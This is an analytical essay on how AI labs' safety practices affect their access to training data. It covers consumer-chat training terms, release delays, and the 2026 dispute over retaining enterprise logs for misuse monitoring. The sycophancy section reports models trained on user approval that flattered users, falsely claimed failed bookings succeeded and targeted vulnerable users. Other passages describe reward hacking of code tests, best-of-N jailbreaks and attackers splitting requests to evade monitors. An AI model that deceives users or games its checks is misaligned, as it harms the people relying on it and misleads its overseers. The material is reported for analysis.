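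The amount of data an entrant needs to catch up depends heavily on how strict the standard is. If *L* is 1 and the incumbent gives 10% of its examples the safety answer, *G* is 0.01. If the incumbent raises that share to 20%, *G* becomes 0.04 and the entrant needs only about 1/59 as much data.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also consider an incumbent with a limited amount of data. If that amount is small, the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent, despite its looser standard. In a middle range, which they note is fairly narrow, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data multiplies the entrant's requirement by only about 5.6. Beyond that range, more data for the incumbent hardly raises the requirement. If the entrant also has a safety limit, it can still catch up as long as its limit is looser than the incumbent's, but it needs much more data as the two limits converge. Halving the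 difference between the two companies' unavoidable errors multiplies the requirement by about 8 at first, and later by 15 or more.

These results depend on strong assumptions: all customers choose the model that performs best, safety and performance partly conflict, and the entrant only has to match the incumbent once, not survive afterwards. The assumption of uneven scrutiny fits 2026 reasonably well, since The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but so far apparently not open-source ones. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that easier entry leads to a race to the bottom on safety, because smaller companies compete by being less safe.

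The model only partly fits a lab that chose its own strict standard. The incumbent in the paper is strict because it is large and people watch it closely, whereas Anthropic is strict partly by choice, and several of its rivals are as large as it is. The algebra does not depend on why the standards differ, so a rival with a looser standard could match Anthropic with less data or beat it with equal data. This could give a lab a reason to loosen its standard when rivals get close, but it does not show why Anthropic rewrote its policy in February.

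Scarce data would reduce this disadvantage. In the model, strictness is only a small disadvantage while data is short, because both companies' errors come mainly from having too little data, and it grows when data is plentiful. So a data bottleneck could make a strict standard easier to keep, provided the strict lab has as much data as its rivals.

The paper's model also leaves out the main way a strict standard could benefit a company. Every customer in it cares only about performance, so no company wins business or gets access to data by being trustworthy. Many real safety practices do not change the training labels. Pre-release testing and a six-week delay take time, which the paper's model does not include, and may leave the finished AI system just as capable. The paper therefore fits a lab that trains its AI to refuse more requests better than it fits one that tests for longer.

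### Data moats and the open-weight gap

Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, rejects the "data moat" theory, which holds that a firm can secure lasting market power by controlling a large, unique dataset that rivals need and cannot easily reproduce. Some policymakers worry that exclusive data will entrench a few large companies in this way. Abbott disagrees, partly because open-weight models have stayed close to the best closed ones. He cites a Stanford report in which the gap on some benchmarks shrank from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He argues that the gap would have widened or held steady if the incumbents' data were decisive.

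More recent measurements are less favourable to him. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on its overall capabilities index widened slightly between October 2025 and early 2026. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table shows how many months open-weight models trailed closed ones, using figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute.

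| What the test covers | Date published | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capabilities | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall capabilities | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

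AISI had earlier measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months, so by its tests the gap narrowed. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still well behind the best closed American models.

The gap also moves in cycles. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) finds that a closed lab jumps ahead whenever it discovers something new, such as reasoning models, and others then work out how it did so. On the paper's benchmarks, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. These scores may overstate how capable the open models are, since developers can build RL environments that closely imitate public tests. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable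 5, yet Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their own work.

Release dates probably make the gap look smaller as well. Closed labs often hold back a finished model for months, partly for safety testing. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days for Fable, assuming training finished in mid-February, and 218 days for GPT-4. A lab that tests longer than its rivals therefore loses some of its public lead but keeps its technical lead.

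Abbott said a steady gap would be a sign of decisive data advantages, and the overall gap has been roughly steady since late 2025. But a difference in compute would produce the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) names compute as the main factor in who can compete at the frontier, noting that Anthropic spent over ten times more on it in 2025 than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Followers also narrow the gap by copying published methods and distillation. The size of the gap therefore cannot show how much exclusive data contributes to a lead.

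A lead of a few months can still be very profitable. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual revenue after releasing its coding agent in May 2025, during the period when open models caught up fastest. Customers with routine work may care less about such a lead. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Better data now improves performance on those tasks only slightly, so it earns a lab little.

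The two sides are mostly talking about different data. The benchmarks behind the open-weight gap measure programming, mathematics, web research and general knowledge. Labs can train for these on public text, tasks with automatic graders, or another model's answers, none of which is very exclusive. Developers of open-weight models often never see how people use them, because other companies host the models and process huge volumes of requests on their own servers. These models stay close to the closed ones anyway, which suggests that user feedback is not essential for doing well on these tests.

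The evidence for lasting data leads concerns records of how people behave. Search results improve with data on earlier searches, according to research that Hagiu and Wright cite, and TikTok's rivals cannot buy its users' viewing history. A company's private record of how its staff do their jobs could be similarly hard to replace, though a lab's access to it would barely affect its scores on common benchmarks. Abbott notes that a legal AI product depends on a law firm's documents, a medical one on a hospital's systems, and a factory's AI product on the factory's sensors and maintenance records. In each case the customer holds the exclusive data, so a lab can build a lead on it only if the customer lets that lab train on it and does not let its rivals do so.

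## Data from consumers: who collects it and who may train on it

Law firms and hospitals can refuse to let a lab learn from their records, but individuals mostly allow it. More than a billion people use chatbots, and the company that runs the chatbot can usually train on what they type unless they change a setting. These conversations are the largest supply of exclusive data that a lab can collect without paying for each item. They bear directly on premise 3, because a cautious lab might collect less of this data or decline to use it.

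### What a session contains that a web page lacks

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for a formula that adds up overdue invoices. The first formula wrongly includes paid invoices. The owner points this out, the chatbot fixes the formula, and the owner moves on to another question. The chat record contains a real task in the user's own words, a failed attempt, a correction and some sign that the second attempt worked. A web page about spreadsheets usually has only the finished formula.

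Coding sessions record more, because an agent working in a programmer's files leaves a log of every file it opened, every command it ran and every error it hit. The programmer's own tests may also show whether the change worked. Reed's complaint that the web has few step-by-step records of work applies much less to these logs. But the model chose the steps, so the logs are better evidence of how today's model goes wrong than of how an expert would do the job.

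Outsiders cannot easily get records of how people use AI. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real-world use, and that the public collections skew towards casual use.

### How a lab turns sessions into training data

Labs publish little about how they train on consumer data, but the main steps are fairly clear. A lab first removes the sessions it may not use and hides personal details. It then works out which answers were good. Some users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but most don't, so the lab also looks for indirect signs. A user who rephrases the same question was probably unhappy with the first answer, and a programmer who keeps the suggested code was probably satisfied.

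A session that went well can serve as a demonstration. If the user corrected the model, the lab can train it to prefer the better answer over the bad one. Failed sessions may be the most valuable. If an agent could not fix a bug and the programmer then fixed it by hand, the lab can restore the code to its broken state and use the programmer's tests as an automatic grader. This turns a real problem that the current model cannot solve into an RL environment.

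Cursor described a simple version of this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its autocomplete model suggests a programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day. The model earned 0.75 points when the programmer accepted a suggestion, lost 0.25 when the programmer rejected it, and got nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

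0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor rewarded its model for accepted suggestions, and the model learned to make a suggestion only when it expected a more than 25% chance of acceptance. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Because Cursor measured the same thing it rewarded, this result shows that the model learned from the signal, but not whether the code got better.

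Ordinary conversation gives a much weaker signal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two public collections of real chats for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification. Training on the content of that feedback improved a model's answers to short test questions, but not to longer and more complex ones. The feedback's usefulness also depended heavily on the quality of the user's first prompt.

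### Who has the users, and on what terms

The companies count their users differently, so their totals are hard to compare. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* notes that OpenAI reports weekly users while Google and Meta report monthly ones, and that Gemini and Meta AI are built into apps that billions of people already had. It also gives May 2026 estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app. Anthropic publishes no total. The newer Gemini figure comes from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

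| Assistant | Company's latest figure | Sensor Tower's monthly estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.2 billion a week, September 2026 | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini (Google) | over 1 billion a month, October 2026 | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month, May 2025 | no figure given |
| Grok (xAI) | 117 million a month, March 2026 | no figure given |
| Claude (Anthropic) | none | 245 million |

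Google put Gemini's users in May at 900 million, well above Sensor Tower's figure. By Sensor Tower's count, ChatGPT had about four and a half times as many users as Claude.

Similarweb, which measures web and app traffic, estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million in August 2026. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that 45% of new users were still using Claude after six months, up from 25%. In June 2026, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer told MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" (*Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*). That judgement now looks too harsh, although Claude is still well behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

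User counts are also a rough guide to how much useful data a company gets. Someone who asks Meta AI a quick question in WhatsApp produces less than someone who spends an afternoon building a budget. Meta launched a separate agent, Muse, in August 2026, and Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by October. According to earlier internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, a little over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week. Both numbers are small beside the billion for Meta AI, but agent sessions probably contain more complete tasks. The value of each user's data may also be rising. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the wider the range of tasks they use it for.

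*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely.

- OpenAI may train on anything a consumer puts into ChatGPT, including files, images, audio and data from connected services, unless the user opts out. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions. One exception covers chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, if the user had allowed training.
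- Google used a sample of Gemini chats to improve its services under its 2025 terms. Adults could stop this by turning off a setting that saved their activity, which was on by default.
- Meta trains on people's exchanges with Meta AI. In 2025 it gave users in the EU a form for objecting.
- xAI gained access to Grok chats and public posts on the social network X in 2024, through a setting that X had switched on for everyone. Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court, and X agreed not to use the European posts it had collected that summer.
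- Anthropic has trained on consumer chats since its 2025 change of policy, unless the user declines.

These rules cover individuals' accounts. Business customers have separate contracts, which generally forbid training by default.

Owning the apps that people work in may come to matter as much as owning the chatbot. An agent that sorts someone's email has access to more of that person's work than a chatbot does, but only if the email company allows it. *Whose Data Is It, Anyway?* (Battelle, 2026) lists several companies that are restricting such access. Google will soon require outside agents to register with its servers before they can reach users' Gmail and documents, and Amazon has blocked Muse from its shops. Google says it wants to protect users' data and its own infrastructure, but the rule will affect Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google's own assistant.

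### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic, unlike the other large labs, trained on consumers' conversations only with their explicit agreement or in cases such as when its safety systems flagged a chat. On August 28, 2025 it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats and coding sessions unless the user declined. Existing users had until October 8 to choose, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

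The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including programmers who used the coding agent Claude Code through them. It did not apply to business, government and education customers, or to developers who pay to connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic extended the time it keeps data from 30 days to five years for people who allowed training, and the 30-day limit still applies to everyone else. Anthropic won't use conversations that users delete for future training.

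Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives two reasons for training on consumer data. The data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. It would also improve the systems that detect scams and abuse, and make them less likely to flag harmless conversations. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice they did not have before, and says it hides or removes sensitive details and never sells the data.

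Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that users previously had to opt in to training on their data and now have to opt out, which puts Anthropic alongside the other large AI providers. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, a group that tracks changes to companies' terms. She adds that Anthropic may still process flagged or reported content from people who decline. TechCrunch criticised the consent pop-up, which had a prominent "Accept" button and a much smaller training switch that was already on.

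Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. Anthropic asked every existing user to choose, which is more than most companies do, but many people click through a pop-up without reading it and so accept the preset choice. No company publishes the share of its users who decline, so outsiders cannot tell how much data the change brought in.

The safety reason is partly convincing. Anthropic could already learn from flagged chats, so it did not need the new rule to collect examples of abuse. It did need ordinary conversations to teach a detector what harmless use looks like and so reduce false alarms, which hurt users. But building that detector would not require training Claude itself on those chats, which is what makes future models more capable.

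The longer retention may matter more than it seems. At a steady rate of use, five years of records contain about 61 times as many sessions as 30 days of records. Old chats lose value, but a lab takes months to plan and train a model, and under the old 30-day limit it would have to choose its examples almost as they arrived.

The episode is good evidence that Anthropic thought consumer data was worth some damage to its reputation, but weaker evidence that the lab would have fallen behind without the data. Anthropic was growing fast on business revenue at the time, and its consumer app was small. The app grew quickly afterwards, so there is little sign that the change drove people away, though better models and coding tools could easily have hidden a loss of users.

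The change also narrows premise 3. Previously, one could argue that the most safety-focused large lab gave up consumer data on principle. Now the terms are nearly the same across the industry, and Anthropic and OpenAI differ in consumer data mainly because they have different numbers of users. If half of Claude's users declined to let their data be used for training and none of OpenAI's did, OpenAI's lead would grow from about 4.5 times to 9 times, close to the tenfold lead in the earlier example of Lab A and Lab B.

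### What a lab loses by holding a model back

A cautious lab can still lose data by delaying releases. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its existing models stay available, so Anthropic still sees what people want done and where those models fail, but it loses the data that general use of the new models would have produced.

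Those sessions are hard to replace because each model fails in its own way. Suppose the old model cannot reorganise a large program without breaking it and the new one can. The lab no longer learns much from the old model's failures, and only people using the new model will find out what it gets wrong. If a lab replaces its best model every six months and delays each release by two months, it loses a third of the sessions it could have collected while that model was its best.

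A lab can reduce the loss by having its own engineers use an unreleased model on difficult work, since it owns those records outright. It can also release the model to a few trusted organisations, although most would be business customers whose data it may not train on. Losing a third of sessions hardly matters if extra sessions soon stop adding much value. The loss matters most for a lab that already has few users, or that needs records of rare failures that appear only in very heavy use.

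Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it collects none of this data. It can download public collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, which holds a million real conversations with older chatbots. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users had one conversation a week, OpenAI would receive 1,200 times that number every week, all with current models.

How much a lack of consumer data hurts Safe Superintelligence depends on what it is trying to build. Questions about recipes or a rental contract will not teach a model to design experiments, and a lab aiming at automated AI research can record its own researchers. But Safe Superintelligence would start far behind if it wanted to sell a general assistant, because it would lack years of evidence about what people ask for, how they phrase it, and which answers they find useless.

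### When user approval teaches a model to please

There is good evidence that training on one kind of user data, people's approval of answers, can make a model worse. This is an exception to the assumption so far in this section that more user data is better.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Users posted conversations in which it praised ridiculous business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on April 28.

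In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how an update had made ChatGPT too flattering. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

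The incident alone cannot prove that the clicks were to blame, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. A controlled experiment gives a clearer answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to win approval from users simulated by another language model. The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice about harmful habits and answers to political questions.

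The trained models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, a model would tell users that a failed booking had gone through, because users who believed this gave better ratings. In another test, where only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company checking 100 random conversations would expect to find about two bad ones, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

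Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in ordinary safety training and having another model screen out harmful answers before the trained model could learn from them. Both remedies helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by teaching the model subtler forms of manipulation. The users were simulated and the models learned mainly from their approval, so a commercial lab that trains on many signals should see milder effects. The GPT-4o update shows that these effects can still reach the public.

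Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one of them, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

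That last result is a problem for any lab that wants to do the right thing, because users' approval, and even their return the next day, can reward behaviour that harms them. OpenAI faced the same problem when it made its model less sycophantic. It reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of its targeted tests, down from 14.5%, and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction. Many users complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

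A lab that refuses to train on user approval probably loses little capability. Liu and colleagues found that feedback in ordinary chats was noisy, and a lab can pay trained raters to judge answers instead. It would lose much more by refusing to learn from outcomes, such as whether the code ran or whether the programmer kept it. Flattering the user does not make a program run, but these signals can still mislead, since a model may learn to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

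The larger risk is commercial, because if people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, a lab that trains its model to disagree could lose users to one that doesn't. It would then lose their coding sessions and corrections as well as their approval. Cheng and colleagues measured reactions to short exchanges, so their experiments cannot show whether that preference survives months of bad advice.

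## Misuse monitoring and business customers' trust

A lab can also lose customers who dislike one of its safety practices. In June 2026 Anthropic began storing business customers' conversations with its strongest models for 30 days to look for misuse. Many customers objected, OpenAI offered an alternative, and by September Anthropic had redesigned its system. The dispute is a rare test of premise 3, because one lab monitored its customers more strictly than its main rival did and the reaction was public.

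### What labs promise their business customers

A lab might retain a customer's data by storing a copy of each prompt and answer. It might train on the data, which changes the next model. It might also learn from usage statistics, such as how often requests fail, without reading any content.

Suppose a bank uses a lab's model to check loan applications. If the lab stores the applications for a while, a hacker or an employee might get access to them. If the lab trains on them, a model that the bank's competitors also use could learn about the bank's lending decisions. The lab would learn from usage statistics only that banks want this kind of work and that its model often gets stuck on it.

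Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not train on business data without permission. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company never has and never will. Since March 2023, OpenAI has applied the same rule to its API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Customers who need more privacy can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise to delete prompts and answers once the model has processed a request. The lab's software still screens each request as it passes through. Anthropic normally excludes beta products from its ZDR agreements, and even with ZDR it keeps files uploaded through one of its services until customers delete them.

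### Why monitoring needs stored records

Checking one request at a time can catch someone who openly asks for malware but miss an attacker who splits the work into harmless-looking pieces. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

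A hypothetical example shows how much it helps to connect an account's conversations. Suppose ten of a million accounts belong to attackers. In a given month, 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else ask about each of three topics: software weaknesses, remote access and avoiding detection. A monitor that flags every account that asks about software weaknesses will flag 9 attackers and about 10,000 innocent accounts. If the three habits are independent within each group, a monitor that flags only accounts that ask about all three will flag about 7 attackers and 1 innocent account. In reality they are not independent, because security professionals ask about all three for work, so a person still has to review the flags.

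Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a different example, called best-of-N jailbreaking. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, 300 of them have a 78% chance of at least one success. A single failed attempt is weak evidence of an attack, but a lab that has kept the earlier requests can easily recognise the series.

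Attackers also use stolen logins, which a lab may notice only by comparing an account's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation that Anthropic reported in September. It targeted about 50 organisations, and its AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

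The argument for storing something is therefore strong, although most of the evidence comes from the labs. How much they need to store is less clear. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. He thinks the labs' real disagreement is over how much of the original text they need to keep in addition to the warning signals they extract from it.

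### Anthropic's rule and the reaction

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Anthropic classed both as "covered models", its term for models powerful enough to need additional safeguards, and required 30-day data retention on every platform that offers them.

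Companies with zero-data-retention agreements could keep them for older models but had to accept data retention to use the new ones. Consumers and ordinary business customers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the conversations after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required keeping them.

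In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still considered retention essential.

Business customers reacted strongly to the data retention requirement. According to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*, Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work the day after the launch, even though it resells the model. Mentat is an obscure site, so the date is uncertain. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reports that large firms, including those three, began demanding new guarantees or reducing or ending their use of the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models.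 Anthropic described the problem more mildly, saying that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention "difficult".

Some of the anger had another source, which was executives' fear that AI labs would leak their companies' methods to competitors or build competing products (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). In July the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned companies about relying on the labs. Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued that businesses pay for AI with money and also give up knowledge, which they must reveal to make it useful. Both men had a commercial interest in the warning, since their companies sell software that sits between businesses and the labs' models.

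OpenAI saw an opening and on August 19 previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to monitor for misuse while still offering zero data retention. On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic had designed it with more than 100 customers and talked to every US bank that regulators consider systemically important, so it had probably started work before OpenAI's preview 13 days earlier.

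### How the two systems work

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a copy of each prompt and answer goes to storage that the customer rents from a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. The customer encrypts the copies with its own keys and decides who can open them. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that the Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team investigates using the records in its own storage.

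Private Safety Processing is similar. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two options. The customer can keep the records on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see an alert's type and severity and use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can share the underlying conversations with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

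| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Anthropic's or the cloud company's servers | Customer's own storage, or OpenAI's servers under the customer's keys | Customer's own storage |
| Who investigates a flag | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
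| What the lab's staff can see | Flagged conversations | Type and severity of the alert | No conversation content |
| Training on the records without permission | No | No | No |

Both systems are now available. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on November 24 that Anthropic had deployed its system with its first customers, and Pogorelec described it a day later as a public beta. The beta did not yet work on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI planned to start in September and, according to its current documentation, offers Private Safety Processing to approved ZDR customers who set up their own storage. It is unclear how many companies use either system.

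OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw ZDR for a particular model and customer after giving written notice. In most such cases it would keep encrypted records that its staff could read only if the law required it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also keep conversations that its systems flag and have people read them. That is close to Anthropic's June rule, except that OpenAI would apply it to selected customers.

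In both designs, customers investigate themselves, which is a weakness. This works well if the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, but if the customer is the attacker, the alert warns them. OpenAI can still act on an alert's type and severity. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer, and it is unclear whether Anthropic receives even the type and severity, though it still screens requests as they arrive. Limiting the systems to eligible organisations reduces the danger. But even an honest customer may miss alerts if it lacks the staff to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

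Anthropic also gives up data that could have improved its misuse detectors. Pogorelec reports that the company won't train them, or its models, on the stored conversations. The consumer chats it can train the detectors on probably contain few examples of how a bank or a hospital uses an agent.

### What a lab can still learn without the content

Neither system deals with usage statistics. OpenAI's documentation separates customers' content from what it calls system data, which includes analytics, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. Its retention promises cover the content. A customer can keep every prompt in its own cloud and still generate system data with each request.

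A lab might notice from these statistics that agents working for banks take longest, and fail most often, when they reconcile accounts. It could then pay a contractor to build RL environments for that task, and its next model would improve at it without training on any bank's records. Forlini reports that many data security experts suspect the labs of learning from customers in subtle ways like this. The experts offer no proof, but most software companies study how customers use their products, and it would be surprising if AI labs did not.

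So the new systems address only part of the executives' fear. In a data shortage, though, usage statistics would mainly help a lab decide what data to buy or make. A lab might learn from them that its models fail at reconciling accounts, but it would still need examples of an accountant doing it well. Labs with more business customers will have more useful statistics, which favours Anthropic and OpenAI over a company like Safe Superintelligence that has no customers.

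### What the dispute cost Anthropic

There is fairly good evidence that the safety practice hurt Anthropic. Important customers restricted its models or asked for guarantees, a rival used the complaint to win business, and Anthropic revised the practice after 12 weeks. It had good reason to, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and that the company was preparing to go public.

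The safety practice also suffered. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this mainly to a customer's own internal applications and allows Anthropic to withdraw it. For up to 12 weeks, some of the world's largest companies could use these models without the stored records that Anthropic had called essential in August.

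None of this directly reduced Anthropic's training data. The June rule gave it more records than before, and it had already promised not to train on them. Anthropic probably lost revenue, which pays for data and chips, and trust, which a lab needs if it wants companies to choose to share data. The size of both losses is unknown.

Other events make the cost harder to estimate. The US government had also asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models, and a series of incidents with rogue agents worried customers of both labs. A company that cut back on Claude in those months could have had several reasons.

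Anthropic moved first on misuse monitoring and asked more of its customers, but it was not stricter than OpenAI in every way. Axios reports that the day before its August preview, OpenAI said it had paused some training work because of safety concerns, while Anthropic saw no current need to do the same.

The strongest evidence against a lasting disadvantage is that the two labs ended up with nearly the same policy. Before August, OpenAI screened its ZDR customers' requests only one at a time. Now both labs offer monitoring that connects conversations, and The Stack describes the two policies as similar. Anthropic's rule may have pushed OpenAI towards this kind of monitoring, or OpenAI may have built it anyway because its own models had become more dangerous. OpenAI gave the risk as its reason, but its announcement also mentions that recent deployments had required customers to accept retention,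 which shows that it was paying attention to the complaint.

Customers mostly objected to Anthropic holding the records. The banks that helped design the new system accepted automated monitoring once they could keep the data themselves. In a statement that Anthropic published, Wells Fargo praised an arrangement that lets it keep its logs while Anthropic runs the detection. This suggests that a lab can often remove the commercial disadvantage of a safety practice by designing it around customers' concerns. The redesign took Anthropic months of work with more than 100 companies and three cloud providers. A smaller lab might not be able to do the same, and would then have to give up monitoring or lose its most demanding customers.

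### Why banks and biotech firms refuse to share

Labs would still like to train on business records, such as the years of lending decisions that banks hold. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as finance, biotech and energy to build superhuman AI for those fields, but that many companies are wary of trusting them. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) adds that a major US financial firm, a large utility and an enterprise software company have each turned down requests for data.

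The labs' requests for specific records that they cannot find elsewhere are good evidence for the shortage of coverage. The companies were afraid of helping a future competitor, which is the motive for hoarding that Jones and Tonetti describe.

That fear is different from the one behind the retention dispute, and neither Private Safety Processing nor Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can remove it. Both systems reassure customers by keeping their records away from the lab's staff and out of its models, whereas a company that supplies training data agrees to give the lab its records for training. To persuade a bank to do so, a lab might have to promise not to sell a competing product, promise to use the data only in a model for that bank, or pay enough to make up for the risk.

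There is little sign that a reputation for safety helps a lab win business customers' trust. The reports describe the same reluctance towards Anthropic and OpenAI, and a bank that expects a lab to become its competitor has no reason to care how carefully the lab tests for biological weapons. Promises about the lab's products may count for more. Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, might look like a safer partner than Anthropic or OpenAI, but it plans to build a superintelligence that could eventually compete with everyone.

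PYMNTS reports that the labs are exploring ways to acquire industry expertise without companies sharing their data directly. One obvious way is to hire people who used to do the work. A former loan officer can explain how a bank makes lending decisions but cannot reproduce ten years of loan records showing which borrowers repaid.

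## Licensed and purchased data

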